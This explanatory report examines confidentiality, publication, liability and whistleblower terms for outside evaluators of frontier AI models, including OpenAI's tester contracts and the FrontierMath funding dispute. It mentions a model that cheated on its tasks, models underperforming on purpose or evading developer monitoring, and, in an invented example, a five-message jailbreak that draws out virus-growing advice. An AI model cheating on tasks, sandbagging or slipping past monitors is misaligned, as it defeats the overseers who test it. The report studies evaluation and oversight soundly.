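# Confidentiality, Privilege and Liability Terms for Outside Evaluators of Frontier AI Models

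## The terms that govern outside testing

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. These developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and for signs that a model deceives the people who run it. They also let some outsiders test the models. An outside evaluator is a person or organization, not part of the developer, that tests a model or reviews the developer's evidence about its safety.

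Most outside testing is governed by private contracts, which settle which version of the model the evaluator gets, what it may publish and who pays for what. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the public rarely sees these terms, and that developers have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results. So when an evaluation report contains no bad news, readers often can't tell whether there was none or whether the contract kept it out.

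### Who tests, and what they get

METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic since early 2023. Apollo Research looks for scheming, a model's covert pursuit of goals its developer did not intend. Irregular, a commercial security firm formerly called Pattern Labs, tests models' hacking ability. Governments have their own institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both as voluntary. Several of these groups may test the same model. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI listed METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs and both government institutes as testers of its o3 model.

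Academics and other specialists also take part, often in narrower roles. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of experts who tried their own biology scenarios on a model and scored how much it would help a novice. Sometimes the outsiders run no tests. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible. Because it judged that few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this work, it asked them to criticise the method instead.

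An evaluator's access to a model limits what it can find. With the least access, it can test only the product on public sale or a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) the developer has published. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen of the group's model evaluation reports. METR did three of them with no company involvement, all on DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models with downloadable weights. An evaluator needs the developer's consent to test a closed model before release.

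A developer that consents to outside testing usually starts by providing a snapshot, a version of the model saved during development that may differ from the one later released to the public. It may also provide a version without safeguards, which answers harmful requests, so the evaluator can learn what the model is able to do and not only what it refuses to do. The developer may share reasoning traces, also called the chain of thought, which are the text a model writes while working toward an answer. Reading them can reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose. Any internal documents it shares may include its own test results or details of its monitoring.

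*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts model access by depth. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads outputs, sometimes with reasoning traces. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each word, and some ability to retrain the model. White-box access lets the evaluator see all of the model's internal activity. Deeper access and more time both make evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

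For its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version of the model, a version without guardrails, raw reasoning traces, a setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire. With this access, METR found that the model cheated on its tasks more often than any public model it had tested on the same setup. METR could not determine whether later models might learn to evade the developer's monitoring, a question it considered more important for the future. METR wrote that answering this question takes deep access to internal systems, which testing of this kind does not provide.

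In September 2026 the heads of several frontier companies promised embedded evaluation, in which outsiders would work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive this access. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four pilot assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and the nonprofit research lab Transluce. The pilots don't match the promise very well. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site with a handful of models and selected internal evaluations, which Transluce says is not comparable to employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reached the same view of the programme as a whole.

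### The starting position in law

Someone who tests a model without the developer's agreement is legally an ordinary customer. To open an account, the tester must accept the developer's terms of service, which commonly forbid bypassing safeguards or reverse-engineering the model, though safety testers may need to do both. The developer can respond by closing the account or, in principle, suing for breach of contract.

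Computer-access law applies alongside the contract. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Other provisions cover damage to computers, and victims with large enough losses can bring civil suits. Congress never defined "without authorization", so courts disagreed over whether breaking a website's terms of use could be a federal crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court read the statute narrowly, holding that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not merely when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. The Court left open whether a contract alone can put something off limits. In 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith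 security research, but that policy does not bind private plaintiffs, and it is unclear whether testing a chatbot for dishonesty counts as security research.

An agreement with the developer removes most of this risk on the developer's own systems, but not on third parties' computers, because the developer can't authorise access to those. In return for access, the evaluator accepts confidentiality duties that can bar it from disclosing any of its findings. METR ran its first pilots, on GPT-4 and an early Claude, entirely under non-disclosure agreements. According to *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to share its findings outside the companies, which is one reason it asked people not to call the work an audit.

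The duties also affect evaluators' daily lives. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and gives every unreleased model an animal codename, which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows the developer. New staff go through mock questioning. METR's policy warns them against confirming that METR lacks access to a model, because enough such denials would reveal which models it has. It also warns them against betting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge.

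### What the contract terms mean

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids one or both parties to reveal specified information. Developers want NDAs partly because trade-secret law protects information only if it has value because it is secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. An owner who shares a trade secret with someone who has no duty to keep it confidential may lose that protection, so even a developer that completely trusts an evaluator has reason to require an NDA.

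The NDA leaves open how a report gets published. An approval right lets the developer block publication until it consents, while a notice right only lets it read the text beforehand and comment. Outsiders can easily miss the difference because reports published under either right carry a line about prior review. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR reports that it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone as a result of the review. But METR also told readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, and that they should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. That seems correct, because an informal understanding lasts only as long as the developer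 wants it to, and a report the developer didn't mind is weak evidence that it would honor the understanding for one it disliked.

Redaction, a milder power, means removing particular information from a report before publication. An evaluator can soften the effect with a redaction statement on whether the missing material mattered to its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* includes one saying that, apart from places marked in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Transluce's pilot combines several of these powers. Transluce has editorial control, and OpenAI gets the report in advance and may request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. A separate clause bars it from publishing any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

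Indemnities and liability caps affect who pays after an accident. An indemnity is one party's promise to cover another's losses or legal costs if a specified claim arises. A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. If a model in a hacking test breaks into a real company's server instead of the practice target, as happened in several tests in 2026, the company may sue the evaluator. An indemnity from the developer that covers such claims lets the evaluator recover its costs. Without one, a small nonprofit may have to pay them alone. A cap in its contract with the developer would not limit the company's claim, because the company never signed that contract.

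Legal privilege matters mostly after something has gone wrong. Attorney–client privilege lets people refuse to disclose confidential communications made for the purpose of legal advice to a court or an opponent. In the US, work-product protection covers material that a party prepares because it expects litigation. A developer may therefore have its lawyers commission an outside investigation in the hope of keeping the report from plaintiffs, though the bank Capital One tried something similar after a data breach and lost. Because sharing the material can forfeit either protection, which lawyers call waiver, such a developer also has a strong reason not to publish the report.

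A conflict of interest is a financial or other tie that gives an evaluator a reason to favour the party it evaluates. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, would rule out evaluators that a frontier company owns or governs, or that have other significant business with the company. It would also ban any payment that depends on the findings. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who hold equity in the company they are testing.

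### Reasons for secrecy and reasons to publish

Some of the reasons for secrecy are commercial. Anthropic lists information about computing power and training among the things it will not make public. Such information can get out even if no one leaks a document. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator with access to a model's word probabilities could work out details of its size and architecture, and that evaluators who serve several developers may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

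Other details are dangerous in themselves, such as a reliable method for getting past a model's safeguards, which is useful to criminals as well as to the developer. Under Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the developer is told before the public about security vulnerabilities that malicious people could soon exploit and that have a feasible technical fix. Most problems with how a model behaves fall outside that category, and Transluce wants to remain free to publish them. The distinction is useful because a developer could otherwise call almost any embarrassing result a security matter.

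Giving an outside evaluator access to an unreleased model also gives thieves another place to try to steal it. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March. It also disclosed that in May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint it had accidentally exposed. The damage was small and METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but the incidents will still worry a developer's security team.

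Evaluators also need to keep their test questions confidential. If the questions end up in a model's training data, a high score may show only that the model has seen the answers. Evaluators who enter their questions into a developer's system give them to the party best placed to train on them. OpenAI says it has offered zero data retention where needed, meaning that it does not store what the evaluator sends.

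The argument for publication is that developers have a stake in the result when they judge their own safety, and outsiders can't check a claim without seeing the evidence. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows how an evaluation was run, or whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. They would still keep some information confidential, as in financial auditing, where the auditor reads confidential records and publishes a conclusion that outsiders can rely on, while boards and in some cases regulators receive the full report.

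Few people on either side dispute that outline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, wants assessors to judge independently but to receive only the minimum information necessary. Charnock and colleagues think developers could safely share much more by using the on-site reading rooms, temporary accounts and access logs that other industries already use. The disagreement over who controls the report is harder to resolve. METR considers review for confidential material reasonable and sees value in trying out evaluations without the friction of formal oversight. This suggests that evaluators who demand firm publication rights too early would get to see less. The objection is that a developer with a veto can get credit for openness while taking little risk. OpenAI's terms with Transluce partly support both sides, since they combine editorial control with internal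 access but keep the results on internal-only models from the public.

### Five questions to ask of every case

1. Who sets the scope? An evaluator can be perfectly free to publish and still have looked only where the developer pointed. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined, so at least readers will know where it could not look.

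2. Who can stop publication? The legal right matters here more than the record so far, because a developer has most reason to use a veto on the report that worries it most. It also matters who settles disputes. Transluce can take a disagreement over redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of management, but no step on that ladder lies outside the OpenAI organisation.

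3. Who pays the evaluator? OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, in money or free model use, and says that payment never depends on results. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, and by its own METR updates page it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. It does take free access and usage from developers. Access is itself worth a lot to a group whose work depends on it, and a developer unhappy with one report can decline to give access for the next.

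4. Who bears the loss if something goes wrong? This is the hardest to answer from public documents. Neither the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published nor Transluce's list of its pilot terms includes an indemnity or a liability cap.

5. What does the public learn? It may get the findings, the evidence behind them, or only the news that a test took place. It may or may not learn the conditions of the work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain those conditions "meta-transparency" and treats OpenAI's agreement to it as an essential part of the pilot, in which six Apollo staff will spend four months inside the company. Evaluators can't take that right for granted: in the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, the terms of the agreement are themselves confidential.

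## OpenAI's contract with pre-release testers

In November 2025, OpenAI published three paragraphs of excerpts from its contracts with testers as an appendix to its post on external testing. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and one opens with an ellipsis, so the full contracts contain terms the public has not seen.

The paragraphs probably come from at least two different contracts, since lawyers usually stick to one vocabulary within a contract. In two of them, the outsider is a "Supplier" that performs "Services" and produces "Supplier Work Product". In the other, the outsider is a "Researcher" or "Receiving Party" that handles "Proprietary Information" about "OpenAI Technology". A reasonable guess is that OpenAI has one form for testers it hires (the supplier contract) and another for researchers it gives access to (the researcher agreement). It matters which one a tester signed,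 because nearly all the lenient terms are in the researcher agreement.

### What the clauses require

The supplier contract treats as confidential anything the tester learns about OpenAI's business, products, customers or research, as well as the contract's terms and the tester's own work product. A tester's transcripts, scores and draft report therefore become OpenAI's confidential information as soon as the tester produces them, and by default the tester may use them only to perform services for OpenAI. The contract exempts information that becomes public through no fault of the tester, that the tester can show it already had, or that a third party was entitled to pass on. The exemption for information the tester already had presumably protects the test questions it brought along.

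Under the publication licence, the tester "retains, or OpenAI licenses back", the right to use its work product for research, academic publication and education. This wording suggests that under some contracts OpenAI owns the results and licenses them to the testers who produced them. The right comes with three conditions.

1. The use must not be commercial. This is awkward for a security firm, since a well-received report is also an advertisement, and the published clauses don't define the word.

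2. The use must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information unless OpenAI has agreed in writing beforehand. Since the work product is itself confidential, this condition takes back most of what the licence gives.

3. The tester must submit the text to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing" before publishing. This is an approval right in the full sense. The published clauses contain no deadline for OpenAI's answer, no list of permitted grounds for refusal and no duty to be reasonable.

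OpenAI's post describes the review more narrowly, as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Even a check for factual accuracy leaves a lot of room for dispute, since a developer and an evaluator could disagree about whether a model in fact deceived its user or merely made a mistake.

The contract defines "Non-Public Models" as OpenAI's models, including versions and snapshots, that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the tester's proposed publication date. Their outputs are confidential, and so is any work product that the tester created or discovered by using them. Results from a version therefore stop being confidential under this definition once OpenAI releases that version. But the definition applies to each version separately, so a snapshot that OpenAI never releases stays non-public even when a nearly identical model is on sale. A version without safeguards will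 probably stay non-public too, because no developer of closed models is likely to release one.

Raw reasoning traces are harder to classify, because a released model produces them but the public can't see them. As a precaution, METR puts results that include hidden reasoning in the same sensitivity category as results from private models.

Because the contract kept its own terms secret, a tester needed permission to tell its readers that OpenAI had a veto over what they were reading. Anyone may now quote the published excerpts, but a tester still can't freely say which clauses it signed or what else is in its contract.

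The researcher agreement is milder. It lets a noncommercial publication include, without approval, information that results from a version OpenAI has made generally available. This permission explicitly excludes results from any other version. The agreement also exempts information developed independently by the tester's colleagues who have had no access to OpenAI's proprietary information.

The tester's duty of confidentiality lapses two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which the tester must keep for as long as they remain trade secrets. Two years is a long time in this industry, and OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 in less than one. The exception could also be large. OpenAI could argue that the details of a training run that went wrong have value because they are secret, since they would save a competitor from repeating the mistake. That argument seems weaker for a bare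 fact about behaviour, such as that a model lied to its operators, but the tester would have to be willing to contest it in court.

The researcher agreement also permits disclosures that a law or court order requires. The tester must make diligent efforts to limit what it discloses, seek confidential treatment or a protective order (a court order restricting who may see the material), and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. This exception helps a tester who receives a subpoena but not one who wants to warn somebody unprompted.

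### An invented example

Suppose a small biosecurity group gets a model snapshot on day 1. The snapshot refuses direct requests for help growing a dangerous virus. On day 8 the group discovers that the snapshot gives complete and correct advice if the user spreads the request over five innocent-looking messages. OpenAI trains the model further and releases the result on day 20.

From day 8 to day 19, the group can and should tell OpenAI. It can't tell a journalist, the UK AISI, or another evaluator testing the same snapshot. It probably can't even mention that it is testing a new model, since that is information about OpenAI's products that it has only because of the work.

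After the release on day 20, the snapshot is still a non-public model because the public has a different version. The group therefore still needs OpenAI's written approval to publish the transcripts, or even the sentence "an earlier version did this". Under the researcher agreement, it could publish without approval from about day 738, two years after the finding, if nothing in the finding is a trade secret. The published clauses of the supplier contract give no date after which approval is no longer needed.

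If OpenAI had released the snapshot unchanged, the researcher agreement would have let the group publish immediately, but the supplier contract would still have required approval. Developers often change the model before release, however. In the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Google DeepMind reported very minor fine-tuning changes between the version of Gemini 3.1 Pro that it tested and the one it released. A change that small might leave a failure unchanged, but under OpenAI's definition the tested model would still be a separate, non-public version.

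Suppose that on day 21 the group opens an ordinary account, sends the same five messages to the released model and gets the same answer. Under the researcher agreement, it can publish the new transcripts immediately and without permission if the publication is noncommercial, but it still can't mention the snapshot. Readers would learn that the product has a dangerous flaw, but not that OpenAI had known about it for twelve days before release.

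The supplier contract is harder to interpret. If the group ran the new test for itself and not as a service to OpenAI, the new transcripts may not count as work product. But the five-message trick came from work product, which the group may use for research only if OpenAI approves the publication, so read literally, the contract still requires the group to ask. OpenAI has publicly described a looser rule. It told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators may publish without approval after release if they run their evaluations independently on the deployed model, while results from the pre-release period stay under NDA. METR similarly reports that it can freely publish whatever depended only on access that is now public. OpenAI would look bad enforcing the literal reading after its public statement, though a cautious lawyer would probably tell the group to ask anyway.

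The group faces two more problems on day 21. An ordinary account is subject to the ordinary terms of service, so the right to publish a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) doesn't include permission to attempt one. The group could instead use a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws. In spring 2026 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get GPT-5.5 to answer all five of OpenAI's biology questions. But an NDA covers every prompt, completion and finding in that programme, so the group would have to give up the right to publish in exchange for a chance at the money.

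If the failure doesn't reproduce, the public hears about it only if OpenAI agrees. Such a failure could matter even if the released product is safe. OpenAI also told the institute that outsiders finished testing its latest model after it was broadly deployed inside the company, so employees may have been working with flawed versions for weeks. If a failure disappears during twelve days of further training, the training may have removed it or only made the model better at concealing it from testers. Outside researchers would struggle to tell which without knowing that the failure had existed.

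### What an NDA cannot forbid

In the United States, somebody in the group could sometimes tell the government on day 8. A provision that Congress added in 2016, section 1833(b) in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, shields individuals from criminal and civil liability under any federal or state trade-secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also protects disclosures in court filings under seal.

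The immunity covers any individual, whether or not they are an employee. The same section requires employers to mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees, which it defines to include individual contractors and consultants. An employer that omits the notice can't collect exemplary damages or legal fees from the person it failed to notify.

This gives the biosecurity group limited protection. It applies only to suspected violations of law, and a snapshot that gives dangerous advice may not violate any. The official must be American, so a report to the UK AISI is not covered. The immunity is also limited to trade-secret law. The National Law Review concluded that it apparently does not cover claims such as breach of fiduciary duty. On the statute's wording, it also does not cover breach of contract, the obvious claim against someone who signed an NDA. American courts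 sometimes refuse on public-policy grounds to enforce NDAs against people who report wrongdoing, but a three-person nonprofit may not want to rely on that.

Whistleblower laws could fill the gap, since some of them cover dangers that break no law. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, does this for "covered employees". According to the text on Counsel Stack, a frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from disclosing certain information to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or responsible people inside the company. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people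 or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. Help with a dangerous virus might well meet that high threshold.

However, the group's members are not OpenAI's employees. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Tech Policy Press points out that this leaves out external auditors too. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, companies that provide evaluations get no protection from retaliation for making a report or taking part in a government investigation. The institute thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. A group that tests models from several developers would find that hard to argue.

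New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it differs in covering contractors and dangers that break no law, including significant harm to a single person. But whistleblower laws mostly address the relationship between a worker and an employer, and evaluators' staff work for the evaluator. OpenAI can't fire them, but it can decline to send the next snapshot, and retaliation of that kind is much harder to prove or remedy than a firing.

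The companies' own whistleblowing policies go further than California law, but the companies can change them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all told the Future of Life Institute that their policies protect contractors, research collaborators, and suppliers with access to company systems. OpenAI added that its confidentiality clauses have exceptions for reports to regulators, but it was answering a question about employment, separation and settlement agreements, so this doesn't show whether its testing contracts have the same exceptions.

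The survey also asked which concerns each policy explicitly covers. Anthropic and Meta included misleading statements to outsiders, with evaluators among the examples, but OpenAI did not. A false statement to an evaluator might still fall under a category OpenAI did select, such as violations of law. Explicit coverage would be better, because evaluators depend on what developers tell them.

### The GPT-5 report

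METR's *Progress Report* (2025) called its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 a big step forward, partly because of a new "assurance checklist". OpenAI answered questions about the model, and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

OpenAI reviewed the resulting report before it was released and cites it as an example of work published after a confidentiality and accuracy check. The public version was redacted, although the Future of Life Institute recorded that METR had published "the full report". Replying to a question on the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato of METR said it left out details and specific language from the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on August 1. Sato added that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions, as the report stated in its note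 on independence.

The list is more useful than a bare assurance, because readers learn what kind of material is missing. But the missing items matter, because outsiders would need the exact wording of the checklist to judge how much OpenAI had promised, and they would want to read the reasoning traces themselves.

METR's next OpenAI evaluation, of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, shows more clearly what such assurances look like. METR published a table that pairs its key assumptions with summaries of OpenAI's answers. OpenAI stated, for instance, that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results. METR told readers that it had not verified these statements.

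For one assumption, OpenAI's entry in the table says only that it shared confidential information. The assumption was how far OpenAI's internal models were ahead of its public ones, which METR needed in order to estimate an upper limit on what OpenAI's models might do six months later. Before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject, METR guessed 60 days. It measured capability by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time, which was about 2 hours 40 minutes for this model. The projection gave a worst case of about 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. After OpenAI shared the confidential information, METR felt more confident that a conservative limit of 20 hours was justified.

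Readers can check METR's arithmetic but not that input. The NDA gave METR more information, which probably made its conclusion more accurate. In return, METR accepted a veto, and it disclosed the same veto in nearly the same words for GPT-5.6 Sol seven months later. This suggests that the terms for this kind of evaluation had not changed.

In its answer to the 2026 survey, OpenAI quoted METR as saying it "did not make changes to conclusions, takeaways or tone" because of the review. OpenAI did not quote METR's warning about the legal right to block, which appears two sentences later in the same footnote.

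### What other developers allow

In its 2025 survey and again for its mid-2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute also asked the other developers about publication. The companies supplied the answers themselves, mostly by choosing from a fixed list.

| Developer | Publication terms in 2025 | Publication terms in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Approval needed for pre-release results, but not for an evaluator's own tests of the released model | The same |
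| Anthropic | Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction | The same |
| Google DeepMind | Company staff wrote the reports, and evaluators were unnamed | The company publishes its own summary and has the final say on it; evaluators are named |
| xAI | Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction; evaluators were unnamed | No survey response |
| Z.ai | Evaluators may publish without approval after release | No outside pre-release testing |

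The survey option "after company review/possible redaction" doesn't separate companies that can block a report from those that can only comment on it and strike out confidential details, which is the most important distinction. OpenAI chose this option, and its contract requires written approval, so the option evidently includes vetoes. Anthropic and xAI chose it too, but the survey alone doesn't show whether they can veto a report.

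Google DeepMind's terms look the most restrictive. In 2025 its evaluators chose their own methods, then handed over their analyses and raw data. Company staff rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. By 2026 it was naming its testers (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis). Meta, which did not answer in 2025, named eight testing partners in 2026, but its publication terms remain unspecified.

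Z.ai, a Chinese developer, is at the other extreme. Euronews (2025) reported that it was the only company in the index to allow uncensored publication of external safety evaluations. The evaluator was the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which is subordinate to a government ministry and tested for "general safety issues". A state body may have little interest in publishing findings that embarrass a national AI company. Z.ai reported that it had commissioned no outside pre-release tests for its 2026 model.

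### Secrecy owed to the evaluator

The published clauses protect OpenAI's information, but none requires OpenAI to protect the evaluator's test questions, scoring methods or answer keys. The full contracts may contain such a promise. Evaluators instead get a technical arrangement, zero data retention.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it offers zero data retention on request if technically feasible, but that this isn't always possible for some new models or products during pre-release testing. Evaluators need it most at that stage, because the developer may still be training the model. Anthropic's evaluators used zero-retention settings, according to the 2025 index. Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai said that they neither log nor retain evaluators' inputs and outputs. The EU's code of practice similarly bars its signatories from storing or analysing test inputs and outputs without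 the evaluator's express permission.

Turning off storage does not protect an evaluator's material if the developer receives it some other way. Google DeepMind kept no logs in 2025, but it received its evaluators' raw data and evaluation materials. An OpenAI supplier whose contract assigns its work product to OpenAI could be in a similar position. An evaluator that wants to reuse its questions on the next model also needs a clause that limits what the developer may do with them and, in particular, bans training on them.

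### The case for the developers' terms

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) is the fullest statement of the developers' position. The forum wants to keep what assessors receive to a minimum. It also wants assessors to show they can handle privileged access responsibly before they get it, to sign confidentiality agreements, and to control who on their side sees what.

The forum also gives two practical reasons: repeating a developer's test exactly may be infeasible if the technique would reveal sensitive intellectual property, and outside evaluators' methods vary in quality. The variation in quality is the best argument for an accuracy check, because a mistaken claim that a model can build a weapon would be hard to take back.

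METR's two security incidents in 2026 support the concern about handling. The May attackers seemed to be after money and possibly access to frontier models. The endpoint that METR had left exposed led to a database meant only for non-sensitive results, but some data from sensitive models had got into it by accident, and a bug could have let outsiders read it. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. METR believes the attackers never found it, but a developer with data from an unreleased model in that database could fairly feel lucky. In March, METR took three weeks to notice that someone was using the stolen access key to spend free credits, about $600,000 worth in all. The delay was partly because METR's own evaluations use so many credits that the spending didn't stand out.

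These are strong reasons for NDAs, limited access and letting the developer read a draft, since a trade secret can't be made secret again once it is published. But they don't justify letting the developer block a conclusion. A right to remove specific confidential details would meet nearly every concern the forum raises. The forum's list of key elements of a good assessment does not include a right to publish. METR has since reached agreements with AI companies that contain no approval right, so at least some developers will accept terms without one.

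Evaluators also impose secrecy rules on themselves. Under METR's confidentiality policy, only the researchers who work on a model's evaluation can generate or see its outputs, and they work in a secret copy of METR's code. The policy warns staff that they can reveal information through calendar entries, which appear on displays outside meeting rooms, and through thin walls. METR logs slips and near-misses and reviews them afterwards. This separation may also have a legal benefit, because the researcher agreement exempts independent work by people such as colleagues who have never seen a snapshot's outputs.

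The policy also limits what staff may say about AI companies. They may not base comments on non-public information, and they must rigorously support any comments with public sources. They may make specific points, such as that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, or that one company's model scored higher than another's in METR's tests. Except in official communications, they should avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company is close to being able to do a particular task.

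Such a remark would be taken as inside information if it came from someone who may have tested next month's models, and if staff made it only when it was true, their silence would give the answer away. So some of the best-informed outsiders have to stay out of public arguments about what unreleased models can do. The companies' influence also extends beyond evaluation reports. METR showed its post about the security incidents to several of the AI companies it works with before publishing it, and made minor wording changes after their feedback.

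## FrontierMath and the undisclosed funder

Confidentiality terms can cover who paid for a test as well as its results. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of problems for comparing models). More than 60 mathematicians helped write its original math problems, which can take an expert hours or days. Epoch kept the problems unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them. It had contributors sign NDAs and told them not to email about the problems.

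OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but the first four versions of Epoch's paper didn't disclose the funding. On December 20 OpenAI announced its o3 model and advertised a FrontierMath score of 25.2%, compared with a previous best of 2.0%. The same day, a fifth version of the paper thanked OpenAI for its support. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, which cites a post on LessWrong, contributors still didn't know about the funding, and most believed that only Epoch would use their work.

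In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised and said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the funder, or the funder's access to the problems, until around the launch of o3. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* specifies that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. Epoch asked before the November announcement and got permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. But the agreement never stopped Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and Epoch told only some of them.

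So the clause explains why the public wasn't told OpenAI's name, but Epoch was largely to blame for what the mathematicians didn't know. A contributor told only that "an AI company" was involved could still have asked which one, or declined to take part. Epoch could also have delayed the November announcement until OpenAI answered. Instead, the paper was public for six weeks without the disclosure.

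### What OpenAI owned and could see

OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns all of them. Epoch AI says OpenAI has the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it gets only the problems. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore run the benchmark on its own models at any time, while its competitors had to rely on Epoch to run it.

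The holdout set lets Epoch check for contamination. If a model did much better on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the other 50, Epoch would have reason to suspect that the solutions had leaked into training. The check isn't perfect, because a company that has the problems can pay mathematicians to solve them. The set also didn't exist yet when OpenAI announced its score. Besiroglu's first reply read as if it were ready, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said that Epoch was still developing it. Glazer said he personally believed OpenAI's score, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

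Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. OpenAI staff said the company had not trained on FrontierMath or on data derived from it, and had not used it to guide the development of o1 or o3. Critics wanted the promise in writing. Outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had kept it, so one of the contributing mathematicians doubted that a written promise would help much. But it would at least have meant more serious consequences for OpenAI if a whistleblower had later revealed a breach.

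A developer that promises not to train on a benchmark, but can run it at will, can still test many small variations of a model and keep whichever scores best. In the discussion of *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, one commenter had no objection to a private benchmark that Epoch applied only to new releases, but thought that unlimited use by OpenAI could plausibly help it build better systems faster. This mattered a great deal to some contributors, who worried about AI risk and would not have wanted to speed up OpenAI's work. OpenAI's statement rules out such use for o1 and o3, but the verbal agreement, as Besiroglu described it, doesn't rule it out for later models.

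The released o3 came third when Epoch tested it in 2025, behind a model that scored between 15% and 19%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* offered two innocent explanations for the gap between Epoch's result and OpenAI's: OpenAI had tested a pre-release version the previous December, and the set of problems had changed since. Either could account for much of the gap, so it is poor evidence of cheating. But for months the only FrontierMath score for o3 came from OpenAI, which owned the test.

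### What Epoch changed

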